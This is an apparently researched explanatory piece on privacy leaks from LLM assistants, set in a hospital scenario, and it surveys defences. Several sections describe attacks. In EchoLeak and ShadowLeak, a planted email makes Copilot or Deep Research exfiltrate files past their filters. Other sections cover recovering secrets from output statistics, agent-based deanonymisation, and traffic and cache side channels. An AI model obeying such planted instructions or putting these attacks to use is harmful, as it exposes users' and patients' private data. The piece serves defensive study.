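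Many filters for personal data search for recognisable patterns, such as names, phone numbers and identity numbers, regardless of the setting. Such a filter would miss "she lost the baby in March", and it might delete the phone number that the specialist needs to reach the patient. To avoid both errors, it would need information about who will receive the text and why.

### What assistants do with stored memories

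Many assistants save facts from earlier conversations and add them to the context of later ones. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use such memories appropriately. It uses ten fictional people with about 147 personal details each. Models write messages for these people, such as a loan application to a bank or a description of symptoms for an emergency department. For a typical message, about 7 of the details were necessary to include and 84 were inappropriate.

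GPT-5 labelled the details from the viewpoints of three types of people, from very private to unconcerned, and the researchers counted only details on which all three agreed. The leaks should be fairly clear-cut, so the main concern is that GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the test used its own labels. Each model wrote every message five times. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

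| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. Models often chose the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5, for example, gave a financial aid office 82% of the necessary financial details and 14% of the unnecessary ones. Some mistakes were stranger, such as a message to an emergency department that mentioned legal fees and a withheld bonus.

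Leaks also accumulate with use. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the details after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after five rounds of the same 40 tasks. If every detail had an independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each round, five rounds would leak about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵). The lower observed figure suggests that the same details often leaked again, but repetition still exposed many new ones. A single test would therefore understate what an assistant might disclose over a year of ordinary use.

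These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful, but *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found serious problems in five commercial assistants tested in June and July 2026. The tests used two invented users with 83 types of personal detail, which came up in conversation without any request to remember them. ChatGPT stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%. On average, direct questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory lists that users can open.

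Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself, so the researchers tested whether it would pass stored details to an outsider. It did so in 31.9% of tests, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once. It mostly protected identifiers such as phone numbers and legal names, which had a leakage rate of 10%, but it revealed a miscarriage, a family estrangement and heavy drinking. One would expect this pattern from safeguards that look for names and numbers. The researchers crafted the outside text for this test, so ordinary emails may cause much less leakage.

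Everyday wording can also make an assistant store more details. When the invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", the share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. Claude went from storing no identifiers to storing half of them. If a patient writes "please remember that my sister has epilepsy" to a hospital, an assistant with memory switched on might treat the phrase as an instruction to itself.

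Deleting the memories did not always work. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of direct questions with the right detail, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. They chose unusual details so that lucky guesses would be rare. Copilot's rate was 23.8% after one kind of conversation and 1.9% after the other, so the result may depend on something outsiders can't see, perhaps how quickly each service carries out a deletion.

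Workplace assistants can also disclose sensitive information from the documents they retrieve. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on essential information and withhold sensitive information found alongside it. Violation rates for leading models ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

### Facts that no single conversation contains

Checking each memory as the assistant saves it would still miss facts that the assistant can infer only by combining several. Suppose a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later, the assistant reads in a public directory that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. None of these records is sensitive alone, but together they show that the user is going to counselling, and where and when. An assistant that only has to write a packing list for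 that day might mention the counselling.

In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 fictional cases of this kind. They tested six memory systems with the same small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and gave it ordinary tasks that didn't require the sensitive fact. They counted a case as a disclosure if the model stated the whole fact in at least two of three attempts. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. With the full conversations in its context, the model disclosed the fact in 22.9% of cases, and with no history it never did.

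Much of the risk came from the links between records. When the researchers replaced the shared names and codes that tied records to one person, but left the service, place and date visible, disclosures fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system, but only from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. AI models judged all the answers, and the researchers had not yet checked those judgements systematically against human ones.

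### Private data in the reasoning

Some services hide a model's written reasoning, or reasoning trace, but others display it above the reply, where it can disclose personal information that the reply leaves out.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models the profile of a fictional user and asked whether to share one item from it in a situation such as booking a restaurant table. They told the models to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning. Six of the eight reasoning models did so less than 1% of the time, and between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces contained private data. In about three quarters of the reasoning leaks the researchers examined, the model had simply recalled a single value. For example, when asked about the user's age, it wrote the age down before considering whether to share it.

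Lengthening the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens made the answers about 10 percentage points more private, but raised the share of reasoning traces with private data by about 12 points. Models also continued their reasoning in the final answer 5.55% of the time. In 24.7% of cases, the reasoning extracted by a simple attack revealed private data that the extracted instructions did not.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports the same problem in newer open models that held confidential records about other people. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. For Qwen3 8B, switching reasoning on cut leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning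 made no significant difference. Most models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that looks for the original wording could miss them.

A reasoning trace therefore needs the same protection as the records in the context. The hospital shouldn't show a patient the assistant's reasoning if it wouldn't show them the nurse's screen.

### How did an email make Copilot leak company files?

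Outsiders can also cause leaks deliberately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using emails and files they can open. Copilot put emails from outsiders into the same context as internal documents, and it could follow instructions in those emails. Its replies could also cause the employee's software to contact an outside server automatically. An attacker could therefore send one email, wait for the employee to ask Copilot a suitable question, and receive confidential data without the employee clicking on anything.

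Copilot already had a classifier for planted instructions, a filter for links in its replies, and a list of approved web destinations. Researchers at Aim Security found a gap in each. They reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, announced it on 11 June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it against customers.

*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes that score to Microsoft and reports a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The flaw was serious by either score, because an attacker needed no account to exploit it.

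*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. The data could leave directly from the research service's servers, so an employer that monitored only its own computers might have seen nothing. This flaw was also fixed, in August 2025, and no victims are publicly known.

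Exploiting either flaw required private data in the context, text from an outsider, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the leak, even if the model still obeyed the planted instruction. Strict limits on where data may go are therefore attractive, but EchoLeak shows that one overly broad exception can undo them. Reddy and Gujral also recommend separating outside text from internal documents. They note that Copilot would then sometimes ignore relevant emails, which is a real drawback for an assistant whose job includes reading email.

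### Secrets that never appear in the reply

A reply can give away a secret without stating or implying it, although output screening assumes otherwise. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) show this in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret, then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers. All eight refused to reveal the secret when asked directly. But a second model, trained on examples of each model's replies, recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus.

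This probably happens because the model avoids the number it has to protect, and the number's absence becomes a clue. In the experiments, other numbers in the context stayed hidden because nobody had told the model to avoid them. Stricter instructions made the leak worse for Opus. The second model guessed each digit correctly 5% of the time after a one-line instruction and 64% of the time after a long, emphatic policy, compared with 10% for random guessing. An operator who responds to a leak with a stricter prompt could therefore make this kind of leak worse.

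These are best-case results for the attacker, who must know which model is in use and how long the secret is. Requests for lists of numbers revealed by far the most, while open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits.

The results for ordinary prose are less alarming. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to detect from routine messages whether the context of Claude Opus 4.6 had contained a certain memory, such as a health condition. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the memories that were present. A language model that only checked the messages for explicit mentions detected 8.2%. The difference comes from a single fictional user, so it is weak evidence of how much a hospital's summaries would reveal.

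An attacker using planted instructions recovered a complete Social Security number from a realistic personal assistant in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had disclosed the number when simply asked.

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a similar leak for open models. Someone who has the weights and the rest of the prompt can compare possible secrets by how likely each would make the model's reply. Others have recovered prompts from token probabilities in a similar way. The only dependable way to protect a password or an identity number is to keep it out of the context. A separate program can insert the number into a form after the model has finished.

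### Checking permissions before retrieval

An operator can enforce that kind of separation with permission checks. Du and colleagues describe several attacks in which people with ordinary access to an assistant extracted text from its private document collection. If the hospital's assistant fetches only the files a nurse may open, that nurse can't extract the others in this way.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a strict version for assistants that serve several people. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the memory only if

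V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and A is the memory's original audience. Suppose a nurse and a doctor discuss the letter with the assistant. The assistant can use that memory later with the nurse alone, but not in a meeting that includes an outside physiotherapist. If it can't tell who is present, it uses only public information. The rule also limits planted text, which can't reach anyone outside the conversation where it first appeared, though it can still mislead the people who were there.

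No forbidden fact entered the context in any of 79 artificial scenarios. This result follows from the rule, so it mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. Liu calls the evidence preliminary and accepts that the rule blocks too much. For example, the assistant would withhold the letter even if the physiotherapist had already heard about it from the patient.

The rule also wouldn't prevent most of the leaks in *CIMemories*. When a user asks for a letter to their landlord, the user is the only person in the conversation, so every memory is available. The leak happens when the letter is sent. The operator could count the landlord as a viewer, but then the assistant could never tell a recipient anything new, including symptoms a new doctor needs to know.

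If the hospital keeps a separate memory for each patient, the assistant can't mix up two patients, and it has fewer records to combine into a sensitive fact. But the sister's diagnosis is in the patient's own file, so separate memories wouldn't keep it out of the summary.

### What redaction and output filters cost

Once information is in the memory, an operator can still change what the model receives or what leaves the system. Yang and colleagues compared five such controls on their cases. The table gives the results for A-Mem, the memory system with the most disclosures.

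| Control | Cases with a disclosure | Tasks completed | Full or partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20% | 7% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20% | 3% |
| Redacting personal values | 0% | 5% | 27% |
| Removing links between records | 5.6% | 19% | 14% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13% | 9% |
| Output filter | 0% | 28% | 8% |

The privacy instruction had almost no effect here. With another memory system, MemGPT, it cut disclosures from 11.1% to 5.9%, but refusals rose from 10.0% to 18.8%. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found that instructions to be careful reduced leaks from GPT-5 only by making it share less of everything.

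Redaction stopped the disclosures but cut task completion by about three quarters. That is a poor trade for a hospital, where a doctor often needs the diagnosis that would be redacted. Redacting the reasoning is less drastic but also less effective. When Green and colleagues replaced private values in the reasoning with placeholders before the model answered, privacy improved by 3.13 percentage points on average and usefulness fell by 8.13.

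The output filter seems to do best, since completion went up, mostly on tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. Completion did not improve in the same way on tasks that tested the content of the answer. The filter was a separate model that was given information about what each task allowed, which a real operator would have to supply. It also runs after the answer has been written, so it can't protect the reasoning or catch a secret that the reply reveals only statistically.

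Task completion was low even without any controls, so the differences may not carry over to stronger models. Still, they suggest that the hospital would do better to define what each type of document may contain, and check each document against that, than to delete every personal detail before the model starts.

### Where training still helps

A model can learn to judge what belongs in a message. Yang and colleagues tested a published model that its developers had trained for contextual integrity. It disclosed less than the model it was built from, but still disclosed some facts and completed fewer of the tasks that tested content. Reasoning, which models also learn through training, reduced inappropriate sharing in *CIMemories* with almost no loss of necessary details, though only one pair of Qwen models was compared.

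Training can also make inappropriate disclosures more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start to volunteer memories wherever they seem useful, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on excellent summaries should therefore test it again for inappropriate disclosures, even if none of the training examples contained one.

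Training makes an assistant less likely to follow any given planted instruction, which matters because no operator can keep all outside text away from an assistant that reads letters. Astra resisted nearly all such attacks in OpenAI's own tests, but an attacker can send many letters, so it is still worth limiting what data the assistant can access and where it can send that data.

Training may be the main remedy for secrets that can be inferred from patterns in a model's outputs. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training a model to produce a protected number about as often as any other, so that nobody can identify the number by noticing that the model avoids it. This is feasible for short numbers. For secrets in ordinary language, nobody knows which of the countless possible phrasings the model would have to produce about equally often.

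### From a few clues to a name

A model can also reveal information that isn't in its context. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They found that neither anonymising the text nor training the models to behave safely was an effective defence at the time. They also warned that chatbots could draw out personal information by asking innocent-looking questions.

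Inference can identify a person because a few ordinary facts can rule out almost everyone else. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together identify 87% of people in the United States. Investigators have long been able to use such clues, but collecting them from someone's posts took hours, which protected most people because they weren't worth the effort.

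Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave agents with web search a description based on each person's posts. The agents named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, and made no guess in nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or at most about $6 per correct identification when unsuccessful attempts are included.

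The 67% figure is probably too high for people who want to stay anonymous, because they are likely to be more careful than people who link to their real profiles. In a more realistic test, the agents tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details. They appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly, and they refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and can't be certain of them.

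To work at a larger scale, the researchers built a system that extracts clues from posts, searches for similar profiles and compares the best candidates. When linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, it found 45.1% of the matches, with 99% of its guesses correct. A method adapted from an earlier attack on film ratings found 0.1%. The researchers also tested the system on Reddit users with 10,000 candidate accounts. Extrapolating to a million candidates, they estimated that it would still find about 35% of matches with 90% of its guesses correct, though they describe this estimate as coarse.

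These guesses become less reliable if many of the people an attacker is looking for aren't among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

where precision is the share of guesses that are right and π is the share of targets who have a match at all. T and F are the rates of right and wrong guesses for those targets, and N is the rate of guesses for targets with no match. Suppose T is 60% and both error rates are 5%. If everyone has a match, 92% of guesses are right. If only one target in 100 has a match, the figure falls to about 11%, and most of the people whom the system names are the wrong ones. An attacker can respond by guessing only when very confident. Even when one target in 10,000 had a match, the researchers estimated that their system could find about 9% of matches with 90% of its guesses correct.

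All these measurements concern text, but Du and colleagues point out that many newer models can also reason about images, which gives an attacker more clues to combine.

### Can anyone prevent these inferences?

Permission checks do little here, because the attacker uses public posts or text they already have. A model can refuse a direct request to unmask someone, and the agents didn't name 22 of the scientists, perhaps in some cases because the model refused. But Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals or misuse monitoring can prevent such attacks, since summarising, searching and ranking each look like normal work. In an earlier study of the same interviews, Li split the task into harmless-looking parts and recovered 6 of 24 identities.

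Filtering the training data is unlikely to help much either. The models may have seen some of these posts in training, but results improved when they reasoned for longer, so memorisation doesn't fully explain their success. A developer can't easily remove the ability to draw conclusions from scattered facts without making the model worse at its job. The hospital's assistant uses the same ability to detect that two of a patient's medicines shouldn't be taken together.

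The hospital can screen outputs for accidental inferences. If the model infers an illness from a list of medicines and names it in a summary, a check against the letter could flag that the letter doesn't mention it. A doctor might welcome the suggestion, but it shouldn't appear in a letter to the patient's employer.

Whoever holds the text has more control than the model's developer. Forums can limit bulk downloads and detect automated collection, although researchers and archivists also use these methods. Organisations that publish text can anonymise it with a language model, which removes more than names and numbers but still leaves some clues. How well this works depends on the material. Lermen and colleagues mention a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

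They also suggest testing a dataset with AI agents before releasing it. A hospital that wants to share old letters with researchers could have an agent try to identify the patients, and withhold any letter where it succeeds. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that a letter is safe to share, because better models could later be used on the published letters.

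## What can the provider, the network and other customers learn from a request?

A hospital that checks every summary before it leaves the building can still expose a patient's letter, because several outsiders handle the request or share the equipment that processes it.

The provider gets the whole letter, because people who use a hosted model have to send their prompts verbatim (Liu, Guo and colleagues, *Ask in the Crowd*, 2026). Encryption protects the letter on its way to the provider, but the provider's computers then decrypt it because an ordinary model needs readable input. A dishonest employee or an intruder with access to those computers could therefore learn the sister's diagnosis even if the model never mentions it. This risk lasts longer if the provider stores the letter longer, but even a provider that deletes it immediately has to process it first.

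An observer on the network or another customer of the same provider doesn't see the text of a request, but may be able to learn something about it by measuring the size of encrypted packets or the speed of a reply. Security researchers call such leaks side channels. Differentially private training can't prevent them, because it protects only the training data. Du and colleagues warn that privacy research on language models has concentrated on training data, and that its methods may not suit these newer leaks.

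### How streaming can reveal the topic

Chat services usually send a reply in small pieces while the model is still writing it. The usual encryption hides the content of each piece but hardly changes its size:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

where C is a small constant. If each word travels separately, a packet containing "pneumonia" is six bytes larger than one containing "flu". The timing varies too. To save time, many services have a small model guess the next few tokens and let the main model check them together, so predictable text arrives faster than surprising text.

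*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured how much someone could learn from packet sizes and timing alone. McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, phrasing the question 100 ways, and mixed this traffic with traffic from up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

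McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on both the share of target conversations they found and the share of their flags that were correct. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models according to the paper's table (17 in its text), and the lowest result for any model was 71.2%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations.

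In real traffic, very few conversations concern any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms.

This projection is weaker than it sounds. For four of those models, the projected share of correct flags fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to find 50% of the target conversations instead of 20%. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce that drop, so "100%" seems to mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size. An agency that monitored millions of conversations could still get many false alarms. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer could combine evidence from several conversations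 by the same person.

Medical information can leak in this way too. In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) predicted private attributes from encrypted traffic in medical and financial applications. Their predictions were right 71–92% of the time on a service built with the open-source software vLLM and 50–90% of the time on ChatGPT. The lower figures are more worrying if there were many possible answers, since guessing between two would also be right 50% of the time. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attack that aims to recover whole conversations rather than topics or attributes.

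### What padding and grouping cost

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before any provider made fixes. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply to hide the length of the real text. Microsoft adopted the same method, and Mistral uses a similar one. McDonald and Bar Or tested this padding and two alternatives on GPT-4o mini, a model that was highly exposed and hard to protect.

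| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in each piece |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that padding has reduced the attack on its own cloud enough that it is no longer a practical risk. That is more plausible than the small improvements in the scores suggest. In the main tests, the classifier for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, about the same as the padded score in the table, but when it tried to find a tenth of the rare target conversations, only 2.3% of its flags would have been correct. However, Microsoft was judging its own fix, and padding does little to hide timing. The researchers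 accept that better attacks could change the conclusion.

Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models on which it was tested. GPT-4o mini was an unexplained exception. Grouping tokens also isn't reliable by itself, because two Qwen models that already sent more than four tokens at a time were among those for which a projected 100% of flags were correct.

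A customer can also switch streaming off, as Microsoft suggests. The nurse would then wait a few seconds for the complete summary, which seems a minor inconvenience for a hospital. An observer could still estimate the total length of the reply. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which total length helped reveal the language of a translation, but total length provides much less information than the size of every word.

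### Why repeated text can expose another customer

Before a model writes anything, it processes the prompt by computing a set of internal numbers for each token. Many providers keep these numbers in a cache for a while. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider can reuse them, which saves a lot of computation when thousands of requests start with the same long instructions.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that sharing a cache between customers creates a side channel. A prompt that starts with the same text as one already in the cache gets a faster answer, so a customer can tell from the speed that somebody recently sent the same opening. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the difference on one server with a small open model. With 2,119 tokens of repeated text, the first word of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8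 milliseconds with it.

Sharing a cache between customers used to be common. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They compared response times for new prompts with those for prompts that began the same way as an earlier one, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for searching. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared the cache only within each organisation. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policies.

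How much another customer could learn depends on what they already know. Current versions of vLLM store text in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and a block matches only if all 16 are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks, so nobody could find the text of an unknown letter by guessing. But Addagada notes that many business prompts are forms in which only one field changes. Someone who knows the form needs to guess only that field, so larger blocks would not help much. They can check whether a particular value is in the cache without reconstructing any text. If the hospital's prompts had a fixed wording followed by a record number, this check might reveal that a certain patient had received care.

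A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache. It mixes a secret value for each customer into the labels that identify cached text, so identical prompts from two customers never match. vLLM has this option. If the whole hospital shares one cache, its staff could in theory still detect each other's prompts, but the hospital has more control over them than over strangers.

Separate caches make the provider repeat work. Addagada proposes sharing only the opening that every customer uses and separating everything after it. If 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens were common to all customers, the first word would take 41.2 milliseconds to appear, which would keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 common tokens, it would keep about 63%. These figures are estimates, and Addagada tested the defence against attacks only in simulation. Someone also has to decide correctly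 where the private text begins.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes another approach, which separates only the sensitive cache entries. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports that this approach blocked more than 94% of attacks on average. With one large model, it reduced the added delay before the first word from about 50% to 12%. The remaining risk is that the system fails to recognise something as sensitive.

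Neither method protects caches that store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions. These caches match prompts by meaning, so different labels don't keep customers' answers separate. The provider has to give each customer its own cache.

Abu Bakar's experiments suggest that published attacks may be less reliable on busy servers. On a quiet server, cached prompts were faster than new ones in 79% of comparisons. When two automated clients kept the server busy, this fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding more clients made no statistically detectable difference. A second set of machines running vLLM showed the same sharp drop, but two small tests with other software did not.

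Abu Bakar explicitly does not treat a busy server as a defence. If an attacker could make nine independent comparisons, each right 63% of the time, the majority result would be right about 80% of the time. Traffic also falls at night, so a provider that relied on it would protect customers least then.

### Can the hospital send something other than text?

In split inference, the customer's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which does most of the remaining computation. The provider never receives the words themselves, and the customer doesn't need a machine large enough to run the whole model.

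Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a system like this with Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. The local computer ran the first two and last two layers, so the reply also became readable only there. This needed just 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. Each step of writing required a network round trip of about 80 milliseconds, but the system still produced around nine tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

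Running the first layers locally hid only part of the text. An attacker recovered about 59% of the tokens when two layers ran locally and about 35% when eight did. Even 35% of a letter could easily include the name of an illness. Cunningham's privacy analysis also assumes the cloud host doesn't have a copy of the local layers. Anyone can download Mistral 7B, so the hospital would have to modify its local layers and keep the changes secret.

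A provider that owns the model normally knows all its layers. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) tested this case with ten models, using general questions and messages between patients and doctors. They recovered 92% to 99.9% of the tokens, depending on the model.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state. Someone who receives a hidden state and can run the model's early layers can therefore recover the prompt by checking which text would produce that state.

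### How much noise would make hidden states private?

One defence is to add random noise to the hidden states before they leave the device. The noise must be strong enough to make the text unrecoverable without ruining the model's answer. Bell, who had found in an earlier test that private training doesn't protect hidden states, looked for a noise level that met both conditions.

Bell tried 1,536 combinations of Gaussian noise, model and layer, using five models. A combination counted as moderately useful if the model's first choice for the next token stayed the same at least half the time, and as moderately private if the best attacker identified the right prompt no more than half the time. No combination met both conditions, even when Bell lowered the standard for usefulness from 50% to 20%.

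A mathematical result helps explain the difficulty. Let d be the number of values in a hidden state and K the amount by which the noise may change the model's predictions. Let ρ limit how much a difference between two hidden states may matter to those predictions. For any Gaussian noise within the budget K, Bell proves that some difference within this limit has

signal ≥ ρ²d / 2K

where the signal is the squared size of the difference relative to the noise. For Mistral 7B, d is 4,096. With ρ and K both equal to 1, the signal is at least 2,048, which means that the difference is about 45 standard deviations of the noise. An attacker would have no trouble detecting it. Intuitively, a wider hidden state has more directions to hide, and the same noise budget has to cover all of them.

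The proof concerns the worst possible difference, which may not occur between two real prompts, so it supports the experiment's result but doesn't fully explain it. Bell also tested releasing one hidden state at a time, whereas split inference sends one for every token, which gives an attacker more information. In a separate test on the small model GPT-2, an attacker with the whole sequence of hidden states recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly.

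Noise can also look safer than it is. On Mistral 7B, one carefully shaped kind of noise reduced a simple attacker's success to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other noise that degraded the model just as much. When the attacker accounted for the noise's shape, success rose to 100%.

Fan and Wang calculate noise that disrupts a reconstruction as much as possible while affecting the answer as little as possible. They report much better privacy than with ordinary noise, for a small loss of usefulness. Their method falls outside the class that Bell studied, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a hospital shouldn't rely on such a defence until attackers who know exactly how it works have tried to undo it.

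Bell got both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness by designing a different kind of model, which predicts from a narrow part of the hidden state and leaves the rest free to carry more noise. In tests with up to a billion parameters, however, these models were much worse at predicting text. Their error was 1.18 to 2.15 nats (a logarithmic unit) higher than a normal model's, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among three to nine times as many equally likely next tokens.

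### Protected hardware, encrypted computing and dummy prompts

Three other remedies are meant to hide the prompt from the provider without relying only on noise in the hidden states. They differ mainly in whom or what the customer must still trust.

| Remedy | What the customer must trust | Main cost | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | The chip and the software on it | Special servers, and outside checks of the software | Packet sizes and timing |
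| Encrypted computing | The encryption method and its software; sometimes, that several operators won't cooperate | Far slower replies | Lengths and timing |
| Dummy prompts | The software on the customer's own device | Several times the server's work | Part of the prompt |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, use protected hardware to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The model still processes readable text, but in a part of the server that the company's own administrators are not supposed to be able to open. Before sending anything, the phone requests cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. Apple also publishes that software so that outsiders can look for ways it might store or reveal data.

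Protected hardware replaces trust in a provider's staff with trust in a chip and its software. That is an improvement if outsiders can check both, but the protection isn't complete. Researchers have broken earlier kinds of protected chips. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so much depends on how thoroughly outsiders inspect all three. Protected hardware also doesn't change what travels over the network, so a service that streams its replies would still need to pad them.

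Cunningham estimates that protected hardware and encrypted computing often slow a model down by 100 to 1,000 times. For protected hardware, this must be far too pessimistic in general, because Apple and Google use it to serve phone users and could hardly offer them such a slow service. Cunningham also mentions a design that runs only the most sensitive operations in protected hardware and the rest on ordinary chips. It was 3.7 times as fast as running everything in protected hardware.

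The estimate is more relevant to encrypted computing. With homomorphic encryption, the provider calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. With secure multi-party computation, the customer divides the data among several computers so that none can read it alone. Both methods can keep the prompt secret even from a curious provider, and neither depends on special chips. But if an ordinary reply takes five seconds, a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times would make it take between 8 and 83 minutes. A hospital might accept this delay when processing a few very sensitive records overnight, but not when a nurse needs a summary immediately.

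Liu and colleagues' method hides the real prompt among dummies. The customer's device splits the prompt into an opening and an ending, and adds noise to the opening. A small model on the device writes k false endings that fit the opening. The device adds noise to every ending, shuffles them and sends them all to the server. The server answers each version, and the device keeps only the answer to the real prompt.

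The guarantee is a variant of differential privacy that covers the prompt itself. For two possible prompts x and x′ and any set S of messages that the server might receive,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

where M is the method and d(x, x′) is the distance between the numbers that represent the two prompts. The full version adds a small probability of failure. Prompts with similar representations are hard to tell apart, and the protection weakens as the distance grows. At ε = 3, the factor is about 20 for prompts at distance 1 and about 400 at distance 2. The guarantee could therefore conceal which of two similar illnesses a letter mentions while revealing that it is a medical letter.

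Adding more dummies strengthens the guarantee for the ending, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of versions. Going from 10 versions to 40 would about halve the effective ε. More dummies don't strengthen the guarantee for the opening, because all the versions share it.

The protection barely reduced accuracy. On a test of film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.0% to about 91%, compared with 51.7% for an older method that only adds noise. On 500 real questions to Qwen3-32B, accuracy was 72.6% with and without the protection.

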